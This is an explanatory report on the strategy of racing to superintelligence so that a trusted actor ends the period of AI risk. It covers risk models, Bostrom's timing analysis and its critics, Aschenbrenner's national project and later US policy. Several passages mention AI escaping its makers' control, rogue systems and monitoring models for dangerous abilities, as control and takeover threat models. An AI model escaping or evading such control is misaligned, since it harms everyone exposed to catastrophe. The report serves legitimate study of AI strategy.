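# Racing to a stable endpoint: the case for reaching superintelligence quickly to end the period of AI risk

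## What the strategy claims, and the terms it uses

Racing to a stable endpoint is a strategy for getting through the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. Its supporters think the world will be in danger as long as several governments and companies can build such systems and nobody can restrain a careless or hostile developer. They think the danger will end only when someone gains the power to end it and uses that power well. They conclude that an actor fit to hold that power should get it soon, before anyone else does.

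The power would come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The stage before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. The gap between the two might be short. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, and capability may grow very fast, which is usually called an intelligence explosion.

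The dangerous period is the span of years in which advanced AI, or what it makes possible, could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. The threats include AI that escapes its makers, new bioweapons, and weapons that upset nuclear deterrence. The trusted actor is whichever state, coalition, company or other body the strategist expects to use the power of superintelligence well. In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had in mind an American-led alliance of democracies. His version relies on a national project, a state-directed effort to build superintelligence that writers usually compare with the Manhattan Project. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the same year of an "entente" of democracies.

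### State risk and transition risk

Whether reaching superintelligence sooner makes the world safer depends on the kind of risk the world faces. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, so it makes sense to measure it per year. Transition risk occurs once, during the change from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk".

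Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a patient with advanced coronary disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. The untreated disease is a state risk, because it is unlikely to kill on any particular day but the chance of death adds up week by week. The operation is a transition risk, which the patient takes once and which carries a much higher chance of death within a few hours. Having the operation a month earlier avoids a month of exposure to the disease, but telling the surgeon to work twice as fast has no such benefit and may make the operation much more dangerous. A race to superintelligence tends both to bring the transition forward and to rush it, which is one reason people disagree so sharply about racing.

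According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, there is always some reason to reduce a state risk as early as possible, while a step risk creates no presumption for or against delay. The entry also gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to race, because if the danger from AI lies in a single transition, waiting does not in itself add to the danger, and the time could be used to prepare.

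The case for racing therefore depends on a risk of catastrophe that recurs each year until superintelligence arrives. Part of that risk could come from hazards that superintelligence might help to control, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The rest would have to come from AI itself. If many developers try to make the transition to superintelligence, some of them carelessly, and keep trying with stronger systems every year, each attempt is a transition risk for the world. But these risks add up over time, so the total behaves much like a state risk. Most people who call for speed seem to have this in mind. However, a race leads to more attempts and hastier ones, so racing causes part of the yearly risk in the period it is meant to shorten.

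### What counts as a stable endpoint

A stable endpoint is a state of the world in which the yearly risk of an irreversible global catastrophe is very low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord called the underlying idea existential security in *The Precipice* (2020), and the EA Forum's *Existential security* defines it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

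Ord split the task into two parts: preserving humanity's potential by escaping the immediate dangers, and protecting that potential with safeguards that keep working against dangers nobody has yet foreseen. Under a racing strategy, one winner would have to do both with the same power.

Keeping risk low is the harder part of the definition to meet. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, reproduces the arithmetic from Ord's book. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%, however many centuries passed, because the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. Aird adds that the risk doesn't have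 to keep falling if it is low enough. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would total only about 1% over the trillion years that might remain before some physical limit.

The residual risk is the risk that remains each year after the supposed endpoint, and it determines how long humanity can expect to survive. A winner who reduced it to 1% per century would have done extremely well by the standards of anyone alive, and humanity could then expect to last about ten thousand years. Ord would call that an excellent start, but whether it counts as a stable endpoint depends on how far ahead one looks.

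Ord's definition also rules out a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Such a dictatorship might run almost no risk of extinction, so a definition that required only a "low risk of catastrophe" might allow it, but on Ord's account it would already be an existential catastrophe.

### Decisive capability and the single winner

The winner needs decisive capability, a superiority large enough to overrule all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it by the ability to dominate the world completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because the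 dominant party perhaps has to be safe from every attack, present or future. For example, a country with a nuclear arsenal can devastate a rival without being able to give it orders.

Winning in this way could produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. He suggested that an agency with a decisive technological lead could form one by using that lead to keep others from catching up. A democratic world republic would also qualify, as would a moral code that every powerful agent follows and helps to enforce, so a singleton need not be a conqueror or even a government. All of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Winning a race is therefore only one way to create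 a singleton, and those who want the coordination could in principle seek it by agreement.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected this to the speed of an intelligence explosion. If the transition from human level to superintelligence took days or weeks, the first project would probably complete it before the next had begun, and a modest lead could become a decisive one. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom left open whether a winner would then suppress its competitors and form a singleton.

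Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a conditional form of the racing argument. Insofar as state risks are the worry, faster development is better, provided there is a realistic prospect of reaching a later era with much smaller remaining risks. Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should hurry, because he judged that the state risk in 2014 was low, so a decade's delay would add little risk and might allow much better preparation. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, explains that this comparison was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

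By 2026 Bostrom was much friendlier to speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he recommended, for many settings of his models, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But the paper changes Bostrom's position on racing to end AI risk less than it seems to, because he was counting the interests of people now alive, of whom about 170,000 die every day, and the forum version left the timing that would minimise existential risk for future work. His argument is also for superintelligence arriving early, whoever builds it, and does not require one actor to arrive first or overrule the rest.

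### The argument in seven premises

Racing to a stable endpoint requires that and much more. In the list below, a lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability, and alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

1. Exposure is costly. Each further year of the dangerous period adds appreciably to the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.
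2. A lead becomes decisive capability. Being some months or years ahead in AI turns into the power to overrule every rival.
3. The leader keeps control of its AI. Alignment holds, or other safeguards do, at the pace the race demands.
4. Rivals do not stop it. Nobody manages to sabotage, steal from or attack the project before it has finished.
5. The leader can end the danger. There is something it could do with decisive capability that would prevent others from causing the catastrophe.
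6. The result lasts. Residual risk is very low and stays there.
7. The leader can be trusted. It uses the power to end the danger, and does not abuse it then or later.

These seven claims are supposed to show that a trusted actor should reach superintelligence soon and ahead of its rivals. The conclusion needs all seven. If longer exposure to the danger does little harm, there may still be a case for a careful victory, but not for an early one. If the lead never becomes decisive, the result is a stronger competitor and frightened rivals. If the leader loses control of its AI, the race causes the disaster it was meant to prevent. If rivals stop the leader in time, the period of risk continues, and the attempt to stop it may start a war. If the leader wins but finds no usable way to end the danger, it holds enormous power in a world about as exposed as before. Writers on AI safety sometimes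 call this missing step a pivotal act, meaning an action by the first powerful AI or its owners that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.

The argument needs all seven premises to hold, which can be less likely than any single premise holding. If someone gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. That figure does not refute the strategy, because every alternative also depends on a series of premises and the alternatives may be worse. But a persuasive case for one or two premises falls far short of a case for the conclusion.

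The premises also conflict, because a developer cannot use the same month both to extend its lead over rivals and to slow down and work on safety. A project that is twelve months ahead and spends nine of them on alignment has three left to turn its lead into decisive capability, so the time it spends improving its chance of control reduces its chance of victory.

Rivals have their own reasons to interfere. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) argues that a race for dominance endangers every state, whether the leading state loses control of its AI or keeps it. Good news about the leader's alignment work therefore gives a rival no reason to stand aside, and might even give it a reason to act sooner.

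A stable endpoint also has to last. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent any internal challenge. But in the same note he listed what normally limits the damage when a single state goes bad: its competitors overtake it, other states intervene, its people emigrate, and better-run societies set an example. None of these would operate under a bad singleton. The longer the result is likely to last, the more it matters that the leader deserved trust in the first place, because a mistake would be harder to correct.

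### Three reasons for racing

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three different claims as one.

Some people want to race to gain an advantage, because a state that leads in AI would be richer and militarily stronger. This goal does not require the advantage to be decisive or the world to become safer, but the leader must keep control of its AI and avoid being stopped.

Others want to race in order to keep a worse actor from winning. The urgency comes from the rival's progress, so this argument doesn't depend on risk accumulating each year. It does depend on the rival otherwise reaching superintelligence and doing something terrible with the power. It also requires less trust in the racer, who only has to be better than the rival. That is much easier to argue than that the racer could be trusted with decisive capability.

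This report is about racing in order to end the danger. Of the three reasons for racing, only this one depends on the claims that the leader can end the danger and that the result lasts (premises 5 and 6), so someone could accept the other two and still think this one hopeless.

Policy writing often makes these three claims together. In one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, for example, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must win, that authoritarian powers must not, and that a healthy lead would buy time to stabilise the situation. All three might be true, but evidence that a dictator would misuse superintelligence supports only the second. It has no bearing on whether a democracy that got there first could make the world safe.

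People with different reasons for racing will respond differently to alternatives such as a verified slowdown, in which states agree to develop AI more slowly and check that each side complies. Someone who only wants to keep a worse actor from winning should be content with a slowdown if the checks work, because nobody wins. Someone who wants an advantage will usually oppose it. Someone who wants the danger to end faces a harder question, because a slowdown might give people time to reach a stable endpoint safely, or it might only prolong the dangerous period. Which is more likely depends on how much risk each extra year carries.

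## How arriving sooner could lower total risk

A short formula captures the trade-off between waiting and hurrying. It uses four quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the yearly state risk before the endpoint.
- p(T) is the transition risk if the world takes the step to superintelligence after T years.
- μ (mu) is the yearly residual risk afterwards.
- H is the horizon, the number of years the calculation covers.

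The chance of getting through all H years without an irreversible catastrophe is then

S = exp(−λT) × (1 − p(T)) × exp(−μ(H − T))

The world has to survive until the transition to superintelligence, through the transition itself, and from then until the end of the period being considered. People who want to race focus mostly on the risk before the transition, while their critics focus mostly on the risk during it.

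### When waiting pays

Suppose the world waits one more year. It spends an extra year at risk λ and one year fewer at risk μ, so its chance of survival shrinks by a fraction of about λ − μ. In return, safety researchers get another year to make the transition less dangerous. Taking the logarithm of S and differentiating with respect to T gives the exact rule. Waiting pays while

−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) > λ − μ

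Here p′(T) is the yearly change in transition risk, which is negative while safety work is succeeding. The left side is therefore the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe transition, and the right side is the yearly risk that reaching the endpoint would remove. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger percentage than the risk added by a year's delay.

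The horizon H does not appear in this rule, so the best date is the same for any horizon. H does affect whether the transition is worth making at all, because it takes time for the yearly risk avoided to outweigh the one-off risk of the transition. With a transition risk of 20%, a yearly risk of 3% and a perfectly safe endpoint, transitioning immediately carries less total risk than never transitioning if the horizon is longer than about seven years.

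*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk against each other. In Bostrom's summary of the model, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the rule above with a residual risk of zero.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the transition risk is 20% today and falls by roughly a tenth each year, so that p(T) = 0.2·exp(−0.1T).

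| Yearly risk before (λ) | Yearly risk after (μ) | Best time to go | Survival over 50 years, going at the best time | Survival over 50 years, going at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | after about 14 years | 89% | 80% |
| 3% | 0 | at once | 80% | 80% |
| 3% | 2% | after about 8 years | 31% | 29% |

The first year of waiting improves the odds of a safe transition by about 2.5%. Making the transition immediately is therefore best only if the endpoint would cut the yearly risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the yearly risk is now 0.5%, even a perfectly safe endpoint could not do that. If it is 3%, the yearly risk after the transition must be below 0.5%.

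So the case for haste depends on the endpoint being stable, even when the present is very dangerous. If a residual risk of 2% a year remains, perhaps because new technologies keep creating new threats, reaching superintelligence only lowers the yearly risk from 3% to 2%, and spending eight years making the transition safer would be better. The chance of survival in that row is poor whatever the arrival date, since a world with a 2% yearly risk has only a 37% chance of lasting 50 years.

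A yearly risk of 3% is also high, amounting to about one chance in four of an irreversible catastrophe per decade. Someone who favors racing would probably reach such a figure by counting other developers' attempts. If there is a 6% chance each year that a careless developer tries to build superintelligence, and half of such attempts end in catastrophe, that alone contributes 3% a year. But the other half turn out well, and some of them might bring the world to the same endpoint. The formula leaves out that possibility, so it somewhat overstates the danger of waiting when λ comes from rivals.

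### What hurrying does to the transition

So far the transition risk has depended only on the arrival date, which ignores the effect of rushing. A race probably also raises p, because developers under pressure cut back on testing and safety work.

In the row most favourable to haste, λ is 3% and μ is zero. If racing brings superintelligence at once but raises the transition risk from 20% to 30%, the world has a 70% chance of survival. If an unhurried developer takes four years, the world must first survive those dangerous years, but the transition risk falls to about 13%, and the overall chance of survival is about 77%. Racing would beat the four-year delay only if it added no more than about three percentage points to the transition risk.

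At these numbers, the race with a 30% transition risk still does better than any unhurried route that takes longer than about nine years. But if calmer competition lowered λ from 3% to 2%, survival on the four-year route would rise to 80%. A supporter of racing therefore needs to estimate how much danger the race adds, both before and during the transition, and not just how dangerous the world is now.

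### Faster growth and the time of perils

In 2020, four years before *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument about economic growth in general. He later developed the working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, with the economist Philip Trammell. In Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it can already build doomsday technologies but is still too poor to spend much on protection. Faster growth can shorten this phase and improve long-run survival, even if it makes the near term more dangerous.

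Arriving sooner could lower total risk partly by shortening the time the world is exposed to it. Suppose a period of technological development takes 40 years and carries a yearly risk of 1%. The total risk is about 33%. If development went twice as fast and the yearly risk stayed the same, the period would last 20 years and the total risk would fall to about 18%.

The rest of the effect comes from wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them while extra years of life remain valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this reasoning in 2007 to explain rising health spending, and Aschenbrenner applied it to existential risk. If the economy grows faster, people should become willing to pay for safety sooner.

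This argument depends on three assumptions. First, risk must accumulate with the years spent at a given level of technology. If it comes from each new invention instead, the world faces the same risks at any speed, and hurrying gains nothing. Second, speed must not add much risk of its own. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total is back at 33%. Third, governments must spend their new wealth on safety, which they might not do when most of the benefit goes to foreigners or later generations.

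A race to superintelligence fits these conditions badly. General growth makes protection cheaper and better, but a race pushes one technology, possibly the most dangerous one, ahead of whatever might protect against it. The wealth effect also doesn't always favour speed. Jones argued in 2016 that it can be best to restrain growth or steer innovation towards saving lives, depending on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

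### Bostrom's timing model

In the 2026 paper that advised moving quickly, Bostrom uses nearly the same structure as the survival formula to find the launch date that would give people who already exist the most expected life. He counts only those people's interests, which is a person-affecting view. The main harm from delay is then ordinary death. He rounds the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive to 40 years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. These two rates replace λ and μ in the formula.

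His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching, which would leave people with a life expectancy of 40 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people 1,400 years, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

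Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time and calculates how long to wait. These are some of his results, for different initial risks and different yearly rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | never |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
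| 10% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. This case is almost the same as the worked example above, except that it counts deaths from all causes instead of catastrophes. In this model, long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish the useful work, and when there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

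The later versions add preferences about the timing and quality of life, which can change the best launch date by decades even when beliefs about AI stay the same. For a pessimist about safety research who expects an initial risk of 50% to fall by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If extra years of life also have diminishing value, the best wait is 4.4 years.

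Even under the more cautious settings, launching at the best time carries a lot of risk. With all three of these adjustments, if the initial risk is 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, that chance is between 48% and 60%.

### Why he would pause late

The advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from a version of Bostrom's model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. He separates the years before AGI exists from any deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it at scale. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system, because they can test it and perhaps use it to help with safety work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the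 following five years, and 2% a year after that.

With these assumptions, the best pause often ends when the fast progress does. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom also considers a case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, with the same initial risk, but developers can choose to get it sooner. Their best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than the default. A month of waiting is worth most just after AGI appears, because the rate at which risk falls, −p′(T), is largest then.

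The model probably understates how much risk acceleration adds. In the model, a developer who hurries towards AGI loses the safety progress that would have happened in the skipped years, but hurrying doesn't itself make the system more dangerous. The model includes no equivalent of the ten-point penalty in the racing example above.

A race close enough to make developers hurry may leave none of them able to pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the frontrunner uses its lead to take precautions, since this requires no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also observes that it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be long enough for the first burst of safety progress in his model, but not for the year of useful work that follows.

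Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing any date in advance. When Bostrom adds such tests to his model, the developer launches sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision. That is harder to count on when a rival is close behind.

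Bostrom is wary of pauses that governments or campaigners handle badly. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless, so they refuse to do it later when it would help. Research may move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate during the pause and cause a more explosive advance when it ends. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each of these failures is, so the list doesn't show that pausing would be worse than not pausing.

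### Future people, consent and the 97% figure

The most important objection is that the model leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. It counts extinction only as the early death of the people alive at the time, even though extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström found this focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. A critic commenting on Bostrom's forum version added that, by the same reasoning, any previous generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality.

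Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, or one faction in a "moral parliament", and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a small change in the premise has a large effect on the answer. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, his basic formula gives people now alive the longest average life expectancy, about 774 years, if the launch comes after about nine years, when the risk of extinction is 32%. Waiting 22 years instead would lower their life expectancy by about a tenth, to 694 years, and reduce the risk of extinction to 16%. About 42% of them would die before the launch, compared with 20%. Anyone who cares even moderately about later generations might still accept those losses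 in order to halve the risk of extinction.

Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he would not require everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in the tables, even for a thousand-year life. The surgery analogy makes the omission of consent more noticeable, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

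Another critic raised a similar objection, that the analysis left no place for the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision about AI regardless of who ought to make it. He added that the processes that settle the matter will probably not be maximally legitimate, so the practical question is how various people might nudge them. This explains why he could write the paper without a theory of consent, but it does not mean a developer has permission to act on the results.

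One objection to the 97% figure starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, his simplest model would favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, compared with 40 otherwise. Most people would find that monstrous. An all-or-nothing gamble at the same odds is arguably even worse, because failure would leave no survivors to rebuild.

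He answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He built the later models to include some of what the first one ignored. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the statistics match. His reply deals with the 97% figure but is less convincing for the later models, in which the best launch date can still carry a 21% risk, or one above 50% when safety progress is slow.

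Häggström also worries that Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that he was only exploring one ethical view, while readers come away with the advice to hurry. When a critic on the forum made the same point, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper that way. The paper says its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Ageing and the cost of delay

People who want to race to end AI risk can't simply adopt Bostrom's waiting times, because his reasons for hurrying are mostly ageing and disease. Even if AI posed no danger before superintelligence arrived, each year of delay would still mean a 2.5% loss in his basic model.

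A medical breakthrough would lengthen the best pause in Bostrom's calculations but barely affect the case for racing to a stable endpoint, which is based on the risk of irreversible catastrophe rather than deaths from old age. Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell, without superintelligence, to the very low level he expects after it. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. With a 95% risk, it would grow from 6.3 years to nearly 25.

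One of his variations includes danger from AI before the launch by doubling the death rate once AGI becomes available. He thinks systems near that level might spread the ability to make bioweapons, destabilise politics or help to trigger a major war. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 20%, the higher death rate shortens the best pause from about nine months to under four.

Anyone using the main table to argue for racing to end AI risk would have to replace ordinary mortality with a yearly risk of irreversible catastrophe of about the same size. They would have to believe that the world faces a 22% chance of such a catastrophe every decade, and that superintelligence in the right hands would reduce it almost to zero.

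## The national-project version

Aschenbrenner thinks the American government and its democratic allies should control superintelligence. "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, explains how they would get it and what they would do with it.

### From merged laboratories to civilian use

The sequence begins with a merger between the government and the AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner expects officials to conclude that superintelligence is a weapon and that start-ups cannot be left in charge of it. He doesn't think the government has to nationalise the laboratories outright. The Defense Department might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud companies. The laboratories would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would provide trillions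 of dollars for chips and power.

To protect its secrets, the project then moves a few hundred core researchers to a secure site, where the government vets them, monitors them constantly and limits their freedom to leave. Intelligence agencies help protect the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone requires a state project, because a rival who steals the weights catches up at once.

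The United States also brings in its allies: Britain for the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and NATO members for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A coalition would have more talent and hardware than one country, and its members could check one another.

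All this is meant to produce a lead of about two years over China. Aschenbrenner regards a tight race as the worst case. With a lead of only two months, he writes in Situational Awareness, the coalition would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, and even a narrow win would probably be Pyrrhic. With two years, it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Competing companies would have to coordinate to slow down like this, which a merged project would do by design. He also thinks a lead of one to three years would be militarily decisive, and compares it to the American advantage in the Gulf War.

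Once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China and other adversaries a deal in which they give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, the coalition promises not to interfere in their affairs or attack them with superintelligence, and it shares the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner puts the deal this late because he expects any earlier treaty to collapse, since each side would be tempted to break it and race ahead. He wants the offer made then partly so that a losing rival doesn't attack the project in desperation.

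The deal becomes a nonproliferation regime, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons and backed by American power. The coalition keeps Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build new weapons. It also strengthens its defences against hacking and engineered diseases, and shuts down rogue AI systems that escape from careless projects elsewhere. Military uses stay with the government, but private companies resume civilian development once "the initial peril has passed", much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

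This plan covers more of the seven premises than most arguments for racing do, because it includes a use for the lead, a way to end the danger and an arrangement meant to last. The deal is a weak point because rivals would have to give up their projects in exchange for promises that nobody could any longer force the coalition to keep. A government that saw this coming would have a reason to act before the offer arrived, when the coalition is also supposed to be slowing down for safety.

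The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than Aschenbrenner suggests. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and all five kept them. The treaty limited the number of nuclear powers but did not leave one country in control.

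### A prediction and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls "not normative, but descriptive", is that the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone thinks it should. He compares this to early 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then, within a month, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. If a national project is coming anyway, he argues, it should start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that the government has time to improve security and learn what it is dealing with.

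But he also recommends the Project, calling it the "only sane" option. Signs that Washington is getting more involved in AI support the prediction, but they don't show that a state project would make the world safe. He admits he isn't confident that the government would be competent. He argues that the alternative is worse, because private laboratories have weak security, face commercial pressure to hurry, and would leave chief executives in command of something like a nuclear arsenal.

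### The Commission and the Harris report

The idea reached official policy advice within months. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. It proposed long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. The stated goal was American leadership in AGI, and the recommendation included nothing like Aschenbrenner's deal or his nonproliferation regime.

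*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could work in practice. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the research and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Until that changes, they argue, the United States has no real lead, because the Chinese military may get American advances before the American military does.

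They therefore argue that the United States should first use its security agencies to slow China down, then secure its own laboratories, and only then push towards superintelligence. They don't believe American speed alone can provide enough time to solve the problem of control. A national project would also use so much energy that China would know about it from the start, and would probably respond with sabotage and a faster programme of its own. The United States would then have to maintain Aschenbrenner's two-year lead through years of deliberate interference.

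Running and funding the project would also be more complicated than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner, but most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run it day to day. Harris and Harris propose a public-private partnership in which officials supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The project would cost well over $300 billion, the amount the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 and almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Private investors would have to provide much of the money, so they would need a return from whatever the project could safely sell.

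Harris and Harris mainly want the United States to win the race and gain a decisive, possibly permanent advantage. They don't propose a settlement with China like Aschenbrenner's. But they also want the project to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the international situation. These capabilities might be the missing step between winning the race and ending the danger. The details are redacted in the published version, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work.

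They are more willing than most supporters of a national project to consider stopping. They want project leaders to be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if evidence suggests that nobody could control the resulting system. They also want better intelligence on Chinese progress, partly because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all. Until the control problem is solved, they want the project to build the narrowest tools that give a lasting advantage.

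### Genesis, the Accord and the Force

In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and to use them to train AI for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. Harris and Harris had picked the department as the likely owner of a superintelligence project. It got a large AI programme, but one aimed at faster science and American technological leadership. The programme includes no plan to end the danger from AI or to merge the companies building the most capable systems.

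The next two initiatives have "Super Intelligence" in their names, which makes them sound more similar to Aschenbrenner's Project than they are. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The term now covers AI in general in official American usage.

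On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

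The Accord is mostly about safety, so it is not simply an attempt to win, but it does not aim to end the danger. Better controls at six companies might reduce the risk of a bad transition, but they do nothing about developers who didn't sign, and they don't give anyone the power to overrule rivals.

In early December, the companies met US officials to discuss the next steps, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The companies committed to setting up the internal teams and hiring the auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they were complying.

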